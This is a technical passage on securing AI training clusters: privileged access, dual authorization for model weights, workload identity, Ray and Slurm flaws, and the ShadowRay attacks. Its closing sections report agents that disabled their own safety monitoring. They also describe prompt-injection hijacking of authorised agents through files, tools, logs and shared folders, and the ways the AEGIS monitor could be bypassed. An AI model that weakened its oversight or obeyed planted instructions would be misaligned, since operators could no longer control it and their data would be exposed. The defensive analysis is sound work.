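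Sudo records who ran each command, but it restricts people only if the operator limits which commands they can run. The University of Illinois' *Requesting administrative (sudo) access on Engineering IT Linux systems* offers rights either to specific commands or to the entire system, and the university does not share the root password with users. Dartmouth College's *Policy on Root Level Access and SUDO Permissions for Linux Servers* gives full rights to people who run their own applications on a server and relies on the audit trail. Even a short list of commands can allow too much. For example, many text editors can start a command line, so permission to run one as root may amount to permission to do anything.

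MIT Lincoln Laboratory built narrower tools for support staff who are not full administrators. Prout and colleagues describe two:

- **seepid** lets approved staff see every user's programs during one login session, so they can find out which job is overloading a machine.
- **smask_relax** opens a session in which staff can make shared datasets, AI models and software readable by everyone. They leave the session when they finish.

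Neither tool gives the user root, so a support worker can diagnose a slow job without being able to read private files or change the scheduler. An operator can meet common needs this way without granting full rights, but the tools cover only predictable tasks. Someone repairing an unfamiliar fault often does not know in advance which commands they will need.

Strong logins also give less protection if they lead to permanent keys. The laboratory's researchers once had to email their public SSH keys to support staff. *Securing HPC using Federated Authentication* (Prout, Arcand and colleagues, 2019) describes the web page that replaced this, where users log in through their home institution, often with a second factor, and edit their own list of keys. By the time of the paper, 93% of active users had enrolled for federated login. But a registered key works over SSH without another visit to that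 page, so a thief with the key would not need the second factor. A short-lived certificate addresses this by requiring a new login each time it expires.

NIST's advice on the administrator's route has changed too. In the 2024 guide, Guo and colleagues describe administrators logging in to the access zone first and then to the management zone, for instance through a bastion, which gives the operator two chances to check identity. However, ordinary users share the access zone's login nodes, and an intruder who has replaced the SSH program on one, as happened in Oslo, could capture an administrator's password or take over the session. In the 2025 draft overlay, administrators avoid these shared nodes by using a separate path, for instance on its own network or VLAN. NIST also recommends in the draft that administrators use an ordinary account for their own computing jobs, so that faulty research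 code does not run with root privileges.

### Two people for operations on weights

Under dual authorization, a system refuses a command until two authorized people approve it. The SL5 draft applies this to privileged operations, especially those involving protected models or the keys that encrypt them. When an operation involves weights, Thiergart and colleagues require at least one of the two to be a custodian with the highest clearance. They consider the rule particularly important given the limits of private vetting.

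The draft suggests two ways to enforce the rule. One is an approval system that waits for both people, which works only if its own administrators cannot bypass it. The other is to split the secret key so that nobody holds all of it. A common method, Shamir's secret sharing, hides the secret s in the equation of a line:

y = s + ax (mod p)

A key s can be split among custodians as points on the line y = s + ax modulo p, where a is a random number and p is a prime. Suppose s = 7, a = 3 and p = 11. Three custodians receive the points (1, 10), (2, 2) and (3, 5). Any two can recover the line. From the first two points, the slope is 2 − 10 = −8, which equals 3 modulo 11, so s = 10 − 3 = 7. A single point reveals nothing about s, because it fits a line for every possible value of s. Real keys use far larger numbers. The machine that combines the shares is the weak spot because it briefly holds the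 whole key.

The benefit of a second approval depends on how independent the two people are. Suppose each of 20 administrators independently has a 2% chance of having their account compromised in a year. The chance that at least one account is compromised is 1 − 0.98^20, or 33%, and the chance that at least two are is 6%. But if all 20 use laptops with the same flaw, one attack could compromise many accounts, and the second approval would add little. NIST's general catalogue of controls, which the SL5 draft quotes, suggests rotating the people who hold these duties to reduce the risk of collusion.

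The second person also has to understand the request they are approving. A 400-line script is harder to check than "Reload the driver on server 217", and a tired engineer may approve either without checking it properly.

### What waiting for approval costs

When one server fails, the whole training run may stop. If a run on 4,096 GPUs waits 15 minutes for someone to approve a repair, it loses 1,024 GPU-hours, or about $3,100 at an assumed price of $3 per GPU-hour. If this happens twice a day for 30 days, the run loses 61,440 GPU-hours, or 2.1% of its computing time. A 100,000-GPU run loses 25,000 GPU-hours in a single 15-minute wait.

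The operator can avoid most of this loss by keeping spare servers. Software removes the faulty server from the job, restarts the job from the last checkpoint with a spare in its place, and clears the faulty server's memory, so the repair can wait. Leaving one eight-GPU server idle for a day loses 192 GPU-hours, less than a fifth of the loss from a 15-minute stall. This is also safer, because the administrator gets root only after the software has cleared the weights from that machine.

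Spare servers do not help when the fault is in something the whole run depends on, such as the subnet manager or the file system. The run then has to wait for a repair that requires some of the most powerful access rights in the cluster.

The argument for waiting even then rests on the size of the possible loss. Let C be the cost of the delay, L the loss from a malicious change, and p the chance that the delay prevents that loss. Waiting is worthwhile if:

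p × L > C

If a stolen model would cost the company $1 billion, the 15-minute check pays for itself if it prevents a theft in more than about three in every million requests. A 24-hour wait with the run stopped costs about $295,000, so it would have to prevent a theft in one in every 3,400 requests to break even. Such a wait seems hard to justify for an urgent repair.

RAND's recommended 24-hour delay applies to changes to the code that controls access to weights. These changes are rarely urgent, and training can usually continue during the delay, so C is close to zero. An operator could therefore require a day's delay for changes to the access rules, a quick second opinion for repairs to shared equipment, and no approval for restarting a single server.

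### When the identity system is down

A strict scheme can lock out the administrators who need to repair it. If a network fault cuts off the login service, they cannot get new certificates to log in and fix the network. Certificates issued before the fault still work, because each server can check them without contacting the authority that issued them, but if certificates last one hour, nobody can start a new session after the first hour. A fault in the time service can also lock administrators out, because a server whose clock is wrong may reject a valid certificate.

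Operators therefore need an emergency route that does not depend on the usual login service. One option is a second certificate authority that stays offline in a safe. Two custodians can use it to sign an emergency certificate, which servers will accept because they already have the authority's public key. Another option is a sealed password for each hardware controller. The operator should replace any password after use. Staff also need to practise the procedure so that they find any server that lacks the second authority's key before an emergency.

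Such a route is attractive to an intruder, who might cause an outage to make administrators use it. It may also be needed just when the normal records are unavailable. NIST warns in the draft overlay that compute nodes without disks cannot store their logs permanently if the central log service fails. A sensible precaution is an alarm that works independently of the cluster's network and sounds whenever someone opens the safe or uses an emergency account.

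Dual authorization can be dangerous in an emergency. In its catalogue, NIST tells organisations to consider this risk where public or environmental safety requires an immediate response. If coolant is leaking onto live equipment, one person should be able to cut the power. A company can reasonably let one person shut systems down or disconnect them, as Isambard-AI does with its kill switches, and still require two people to restore access. An insider could abuse the right to shut systems down, but that would interrupt training without exposing the weights.

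### AI agents with administrative rights

Stalled runs are expensive, which is a strong argument for letting AI agents do repairs. An agent can read the logs and restart a server within seconds, at any hour. Researchers already give agents access to clusters, mostly to run scientific jobs. *ASCEND* (2026) describes several such systems. One runs agents on cluster nodes through SSH with multi-factor login, and another restricts the operations an agent can perform and caps the resources it can use. *ASCEND* also distinguishes holding valid credentials from staying within an authorised task.

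OpenAI said in October 2026 that two agents had interpreted routine coding instructions as permission to weaken safety monitoring, according to The Pulse of NH's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). So an operator cannot rely on written instructions to keep an agent within its task. The agent's account should be technically unable to change monitoring, logs or its own permissions, even when the change seems like a reasonable part of a repair. The record of what the agent did should come from the bastion or another separate system, because the agent's own report may be wrong.

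Time limits are less useful for agents than for people. An agent that issues one command a second can run 3,600 before a one-hour certificate expires. Granting an agent a single defined operation, such as restarting server 217, is safer than giving it a root command line. Some clusters already have the means to do this. *Isambard-AI* (2024) describes a management system in which people and programs send their requests through one gateway, which checks each request against the rights of the sender's role. An agent limited to a fixed set of operations could not repair an unusual fault, so a person would have to take over.

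Human approval does not scale easily either. If agents make 500 requests a day and each takes two minutes to review, the reviews take almost 17 hours, more than two people can do in an eight-hour day. Reviewers under that pressure would probably start approving requests without reading them. A second agent could do the reviewing, but if both run the same model, they may misread an instruction in the same way. The operator can reduce the number of reviews by letting agents make a limited number of easily reversible changes each day without approval, such as taking a faulty server out of service. Without the limit, an agent that misread its monitoring data could shut down the cluster one server at a time.

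Even read-only access carries some risk. Logs can contain passwords. They also include text printed by users' jobs, so an intruder with an ordinary account could print instructions to the logs, hoping an agent with greater rights would follow them.

Thiergart and colleagues expect many defences against states to work against misaligned or compromised models too, but their first draft contains none designed specifically for such models. The draft's rule for weights already provides one useful limit, because if AI agents cannot be custodians, no number of them can authorise an operation on the weights without a person.

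## Whether a job can prove its identity

Programs make most of the requests inside a training cluster, often days after the people who started them have logged out. For zero trust to cover these requests, each job needs a workload identity, a verifiable credential that belongs to the job and not to its owner. Many clusters don't have workload identities, so a job runs under its owner's account and can open every file and contact every service that the owner can. If a researcher works on three projects, a malicious software library in a job for one project can read the data of the other two.

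Isambard-AI reduces this problem by giving each researcher a separate account for every project. Two jobs in the same project still have the same rights, even if one is an approved training run and the other is an experiment with untested code.

### Slurm's shared key

Slurm's machines send one another instructions such as "start this program as user 1001", and the receiving machine has to know that an instruction is genuine. In the usual method, which Slurm's *Authentication Plugins* describes, every machine in the cluster holds the same secret key. When a user submits a job, a small service called MUNGE asks the login node's kernel which user is calling. It puts the user number and the time into a credential and adds a code computed from the contents and the key:

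code = MAC(key, contents)

The scheduler computes the code again with its own copy of the key and accepts the credential if the two codes match. By default the credential expires after five minutes.

Any machine that can check these codes can also produce them. An intruder with root on one login node or compute node can copy the key, write a credential for any user and submit jobs in that user's name to the whole cluster. NIST's guide warns that root on one node can amount to root on all of them, and this is one way that can happen.

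Slurm has had its own replacement for MUNGE since version 23.11, but the replacement also relies on a shared key. Since version 24.05, the operator can list several keys, each with an optional expiry date, and introduce a new one without restarting every machine at once. Switching from MUNGE to the replacement is more disruptive, because the operator first has to clear the cluster of running jobs. An operator in the middle of a month-long run would probably put this off.

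Slurm also accepts signed tokens. According to *JSON Web Tokens (JWT) Authentication*, from Slurm's developer, SchedMD, the operator keeps the signing key on the scheduler's server, where ordinary users must not be able to read it. Root access on a compute node is then not enough to forge a token. But the tokens work only for requests to Slurm's central servers. In SchedMD's *JWT token questions* (2021), a developer explains that Slurm's programs on the compute nodes reject them, so instructions to those nodes still depend on the shared key. The tokens also identify a user, not a job.

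### Kubernetes service-account tokens

Kubernetes identifies programs separately from people. The operator creates service accounts, such as "trainer" or "log-collector", and each job's specification names one. When a job starts on a server, the Kubernetes agent there requests a token from the central API server, which signs it with a private key. The token specifies the service account, the pod (the group of containers that runs the job on that server), the service that should accept the token, and an expiry time, typically an hour after the token is issued. The agent writes the token to a file in the container and replaces it before it expires.

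A storage service can check a token's signature with the API server's public key, which cannot be used to make new tokens. Or it can send the token to the API server, which also confirms that the pod still exists. But anyone who copies a token can use it until it expires, and jobs that share a service account share its rights. An operator who wants to distinguish a sensitive training run from routine experiments has to give that run its own service account.

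### SPIFFE certificates

SPIFFE is an open standard for identifying programs across different clouds and clusters. A program does not need a password or key to obtain its first credential, because the system checks where the program is running. SPIRE, the most widely used implementation, works as follows:

1. An agent on each server proves which server it is on, for example with a key in the server's security chip.
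2. The operator registers a rule, such as "the program in this container image, running as user 1001 on these 512 servers, is training run 42".
3. When the job starts, its program connects to the agent on the same server and asks for an identity.
4. The agent asks the kernel which process is calling, then checks the process's user number, program file and container against the rules.
5. If they match, the agent gives the program a private key and a certificate that names it as training run 42. The certificate lasts an hour by default.
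6. The program presents the certificate to a storage service and proves that it holds the private key. The storage service presents its own certificate in return.
7. About halfway through the certificate's life, the agent issues a new one.

Someone who copies the certificate without the private key cannot use it. But the fourth step relies on the kernel, so an intruder with root can make one program look like another.

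| Credential | What it identifies | What root on one compute node gains |
|---|---|---|
| Slurm credential with shared key | User | Credentials for any user in the cluster |
| Slurm signed token | User | Any tokens stored on that node |
| Kubernetes token | Service account and pod | Tokens for the pods on that node |
| SPIFFE certificate | Any workload the operator defines | Certificates for the workloads registered to that node |

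Kubernetes and SPIFFE confine the damage from a compromised node to the jobs that use it. This helps little when one training run fills the cluster, because every node then holds that run's identity.

Slurm assigns nodes only when a job is about to start, so an operator who combines it with SPIFFE needs software that registers each job's rule at that moment and removes it afterwards. Most existing training code also needs changes, because it opens files by name and cannot present a certificate.

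### From submission to a storage read

Suppose a researcher, user 1001, submits a Slurm job that reads training data from a parallel file system.

1. The researcher logs in with a one-hour SSH certificate. The login node checks the signature and starts a session as user 1001.
2. The researcher submits the job. MUNGE creates a credential for user 1001, and the scheduler checks it with the shared key.
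3. The scheduler sends the assigned compute nodes a signed instruction to run the program as user 1001.
4. Slurm's program on each node checks the instruction and starts the job. The node's kernel now records the job's owner as the number 1001.
5. The job opens a data file, and the node sends the file server a request that contains this number.
6. The file server compares 1001 with the file's permissions and returns the data.

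The first four steps use cryptography, but none of that evidence reaches the file server. The server accepts the number without checking it, as San Diego's did in 2004. The request also does not identify the job, so the server cannot distinguish the approved training run from a program that a thief started with the same researcher's account.

Kerberos, an older system for proving identity with encrypted tickets, can close part of this gap. The file server verifies the user's ticket instead of accepting the number. Common network file systems support this, but the ticket identifies the user rather than the job and usually expires within a day.

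An operator can also limit which user numbers each machine may claim. Lustre, a common parallel file system, can restrict a group of machines to certain users and folders. If the scheduler updated these limits at the start of every job, someone with root on server 217 could claim to be only the user whose job was running there. The training code wouldn't need to change, but the limits depend on the server's network address being genuine, and researchers have shown that root can briefly use another machine's address on InfiniBand.

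If the data is in object storage, which can check every request, the operator can base access rules on the job's own identity. A rule could limit training run 42 to reading one dataset and writing to one checkpoint folder, regardless of what else its owner is allowed to do.

### Credentials that expire during a run

A 30-day training run lasts 720 times as long as a one-hour certificate. Its owner cannot touch a hardware key every hour, day and night, so software has to renew the certificate.

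A job can prove its identity with short-lived certificates that it gets in exchange for a long-lived secret, but an intruder could steal that secret. SPIRE avoids this by having its agent recheck the running program, so the job stores nothing that lasts longer than the current certificate.

Choosing a certificate lifetime means balancing the risks of theft and outages. The table assumes a run on 512 servers, each with one certificate that is renewed halfway through its lifetime.

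| Certificate lifetime | Renewals in 30 days | Outage that every server can survive | Longest use of a stolen certificate and key |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | About 737,000 | 30 minutes | 1 hour |
| 12 hours | About 61,000 | 6 hours | 12 hours |
| 30 days | None | Any | 30 days |

Even with one-hour certificates, the identity service handles only about 17 renewals a minute. An outage is a greater concern than the load. After 30 minutes without the service, the first certificates expire, and after an hour they all have. The accelerators can continue exchanging gradients because open RDMA connections do not use the certificates, but the job can no longer open new data files or save a checkpoint. If the program then crashes, it loses all work since the last checkpoint. A better-designed program would keep training and retry the checkpoint until the service returned.

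Simple programming errors can cause the same failure. A program that reads its token only once, at startup, passes short tests but loses access to storage after an hour. Engineers can catch this by testing with certificates that last only a few minutes.

Short certificate lifetimes offer little protection against an intruder who stays on the node, because the agent keeps issuing new certificates to the compromised job. They do let the operator withdraw access by deleting the job's rule and waiting for the last certificate to expire, without finding and erasing every copy.

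### The ShadowRay campaigns

Ray, which distributes AI work across machines, had no built-in job authentication until November 2025. It includes a dashboard and an interface for submitting jobs, and anyone who could reach them over the network could run programs on the cluster. Ray's developer, Anyscale, considered this part of the design, and the documentation told users to run Ray only inside a network they controlled and to enforce security outside it.

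Many users put their Ray clusters on the open internet. In March 2024 the security company Oligo Security reported that attackers had taken over hundreds of them, many with GPUs. MITRE's *ShadowRay*, an entry in a public catalogue of attacks, dates the campaign from September 2023 and lists education, cryptocurrency and biopharma among its targets. The attackers submitted jobs just as a legitimate user would, and mostly used the machines to mine cryptocurrency.

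The jobs' broad rights made the damage worse. Many clusters ran as root. On compromised machines, Oligo found database passwords, SSH keys and tokens for cloud accounts, OpenAI and the model-sharing site Hugging Face, often in settings that any job could read. One component that manages Ray had administrator rights over a whole Kubernetes cluster. An attacker with this access could also have altered models during training, though Oligo did not report that anyone had.

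In November 2025, Lumelsky and Elbaz found a second, larger campaign by different attackers, which they think may have begun in September 2024 (*ShadowRay 2.0*, 2025). After getting into a cluster, the attackers used Ray's own scheduler to list every working node and send a job to each one, so they could move between nodes without stealing credentials or exploiting a flaw. They then used the captured clusters to search for other exposed ones.

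To avoid notice, the attackers also aimed to use only about 60% of a cluster's processors and gave their programs the names of ordinary system services. On one cluster, the miner occupied 23.9 GB of GPU memory while Ray's dashboard showed no GPU use. An operator should therefore measure GPU use through the hardware or its driver as well as through the scheduler.

One compromised cluster had more than a thousand nodes and would cost over $3 million a year to rent. On another victim's server, Lumelsky and Elbaz found a network file system with a 240 GB archive of source code, models and datasets. They do not say whether the attackers copied it, but copying it at 10 Gb/s would take a little over three minutes.

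Oligo sells protection against such attacks, so it has an interest in making them sound serious. Its figure of more than 230,000 Ray servers exposed on the internet includes decoys that researchers set up to attract attackers. The evidence about the attackers' methods is stronger because it includes their own scripts and the job histories of compromised clusters.

A firewall would have kept the attackers out of these clusters, so Anyscale's advice was sound in that respect, but it leaves the cluster open to anyone already inside the boundary. Saglam (2026) writes in *CVE-2025-62593 and the CISA KEV listing*, on Anyscale's blog, that every machine there is in effect authorised to submit work. In a zoned training cluster without job authentication, an intruder in one team's job could use another team's Ray cluster in the same way.

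### Ray's shared token

Ray 2.52 introduced a token that every node and user must present. The check covers both outside requests and most of Ray's internal traffic (Saglam, 2025, *Introducing Token-Based Authentication for Ray*), but the operator had to turn it on. VulnCheck, a company that tracks security flaws, gave the unsafe default a severity score of 9.3 out of 10.

Ray has since moved towards requiring the token. Version 2.59 turned on token authentication by default for clusters on a single machine, but according to Ray's guide, the command for starting a cluster's main node still works without a token and only prints a warning. Version 2.61 will require the token on every cluster unless the operator opts out. The latest release at the end of November 2026 was 2.60.1, so many clusters may still run without authentication.

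Ray's token has the same weakness as Slurm's shared key. It proves that whoever sent a request has the token, but doesn't identify the person or job. The token never expires, and Ray stores it as plain text in a file. It also crosses the network unencrypted unless the operator adds encryption. To exclude one former employee, the operator has to restart the cluster with a new token and give that token to everyone else.

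Since version 2.55, operators who run Ray on Kubernetes have had the better option of having Ray check each user's Kubernetes token with the API server to confirm that the user may access that Ray cluster. The operator can then remove one person's access without affecting anyone else, though the change can take up to five minutes because Ray caches approvals for that long.

### Flaws in the schedulers

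Authentication can also fail because of a programming error. Saglam's 2026 article describes a flaw that let a malicious web page run commands on the computer of a developer running Ray locally. Ray had a check meant to block requests from browsers, but it was easy to evade in Firefox and Safari. Version 2.52 fixed the flaw in November 2025. In August 2026, the US cybersecurity agency CISA added the flaw to its list of those that attackers are exploiting and gave federal agencies three days to fix it. A researcher's laptop is a useful starting point for an intruder because it often holds credentials for the cluster.

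Slurm has had serious flaws too. One that SchedMD fixed in May 2022 (CVE-2022-29500) let an ordinary user impersonate Slurm's own account and then run programs as root. Another, fixed in December 2023 (CVE-2023-49935), let an attacker bypass the protection that ties each credential to one message, and reuse a root-level credential to give a compute node other instructions.

A single flaw of this kind can let an attacker bypass all the identity checks on jobs. Operators cannot eliminate this risk, but they can reduce it by installing scheduler updates before others and blocking ordinary jobs from contacting the scheduler's administrative services.

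### An authorised agent that follows hostile instructions

Even a perfect workload identity does not show whether a program is doing what its owner wanted. This matters most for AI agents, because they choose their actions as they go and can mistake text in a file for an instruction. Li and colleagues call an agent that does this a "hijacked authorized agent". It has valid credentials and permission to read its owner's files. The site also has to allow its encrypted connection to the company that provides its language model, and the agent can send data out through that connection.

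They tested four ways to hijack an agent or misuse several of them:

- **Shared files.** The attacker hides instructions in a data file that the agent reads.
- **Shared machines.** The attacker runs a job on the same node and leaves instructions in its temporary folder.
- **Compromised tools.** A tool that the agent uses returns hidden instructions with its results.
- **Coordinated agents.** One hijacked agent copies data to a shared folder, and another reads it and sends it out.

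Their defence, AEGIS, compares what an agent does with what its task requires. It works in five steps:

1. Before the job starts, the user, a template or a language model writes a profile of permitted behaviour. The profile covers files, network addresses, tools, the amount of data the agent may send, and sharing with other agents. AEGIS ties it to the Slurm job number.
2. A monitor in each node's kernel records when the agent opens a file, reads or writes data, makes a connection or starts a program.
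3. Every second, the monitor sends a signed record to a central verifier.
4. The verifier compares the record with the profile. It also looks for patterns across agents, such as one agent reading a file soon after another wrote it.
5. If the agent has broken a rule, AEGIS can slow the job, remove its access to files, suspend it, or end it and cancel its credentials.

Li and colleagues ran each attack three times on a 256-core server. AEGIS detected all of them. Detection typically took half a second because the attacks began midway through the one-second interval. By then the agents had sent out between 50 and 519 bytes.

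They then replayed the attacks in a controlled test to find out which checks mattered:

| Defence | Attacks detected |
|---|---|
| AEGIS with all checks | 4 of 4 |
| AEGIS without signatures of known hostile instructions | 3 of 4 |
| AEGIS with only rules about file paths | 0 of 4 |
| Network data-loss prevention, file auditing or a strict sandbox | 2 of 4 each |
| Analysis of each agent separately | 0 of 4 |

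The paper reports the first two results as detection rates of 100% and 75%. The compromised tool was detected only when signatures were turned on, and they are off by default. Removing any one of three other checks also let exactly one attack through, which suggests that the researchers designed each attack and its matching check together, whereas an attacker who knew the checks would try something else.

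Four attacks are also too few to support a percentage. Even if they were a random sample of real attacks, detecting all four would be consistent with a true detection rate as low as 47%, at the 95% confidence level. The false-alarm test is also too small. AEGIS raised no false alarms in 42 harmless actions, but a true rate of 7% could produce that result. At that rate, an agent that took 1,000 harmless actions a day would cause about 70 false alarms daily.

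Monitoring added little work in these tests. The verifier used about 0.04% of the processor's time. Opening files took 24% longer and reading them 28% longer, but only in programs that did nothing else. In a simulation with 500 agents, the total overhead was 4%. Nobody has yet run AEGIS on a large cluster.

AEGIS has some limits that better tests would not remove. It detects an attack only after it has begun, and 519 bytes can hold about ten lines of code, which can be enough for an algorithmic secret, so an agent could leak one before the first check. AEGIS also relies on the node's kernel, so an intruder with root could disable the monitor. Because the monitor tracks calls to the kernel, it would probably miss data an agent sent by RDMA.

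A profile also has to permit what the task needs. An agent that improves training code must read the code and send parts of it to its language model. If hidden instructions told it to include a secret from the same files, it could do so without breaking any rule about paths, addresses or volume. An AI company can prevent this by running the agent's model inside the cluster and blocking the agent's outside connections. Whole-node allocation prevents the attack through a shared temporary folder.

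Narrower identities would also make AEGIS's task easier. An agent with its own account and access to one dataset can leak less than an agent with all its owner's rights, and the storage service can enforce that limit even if the monitor fails.
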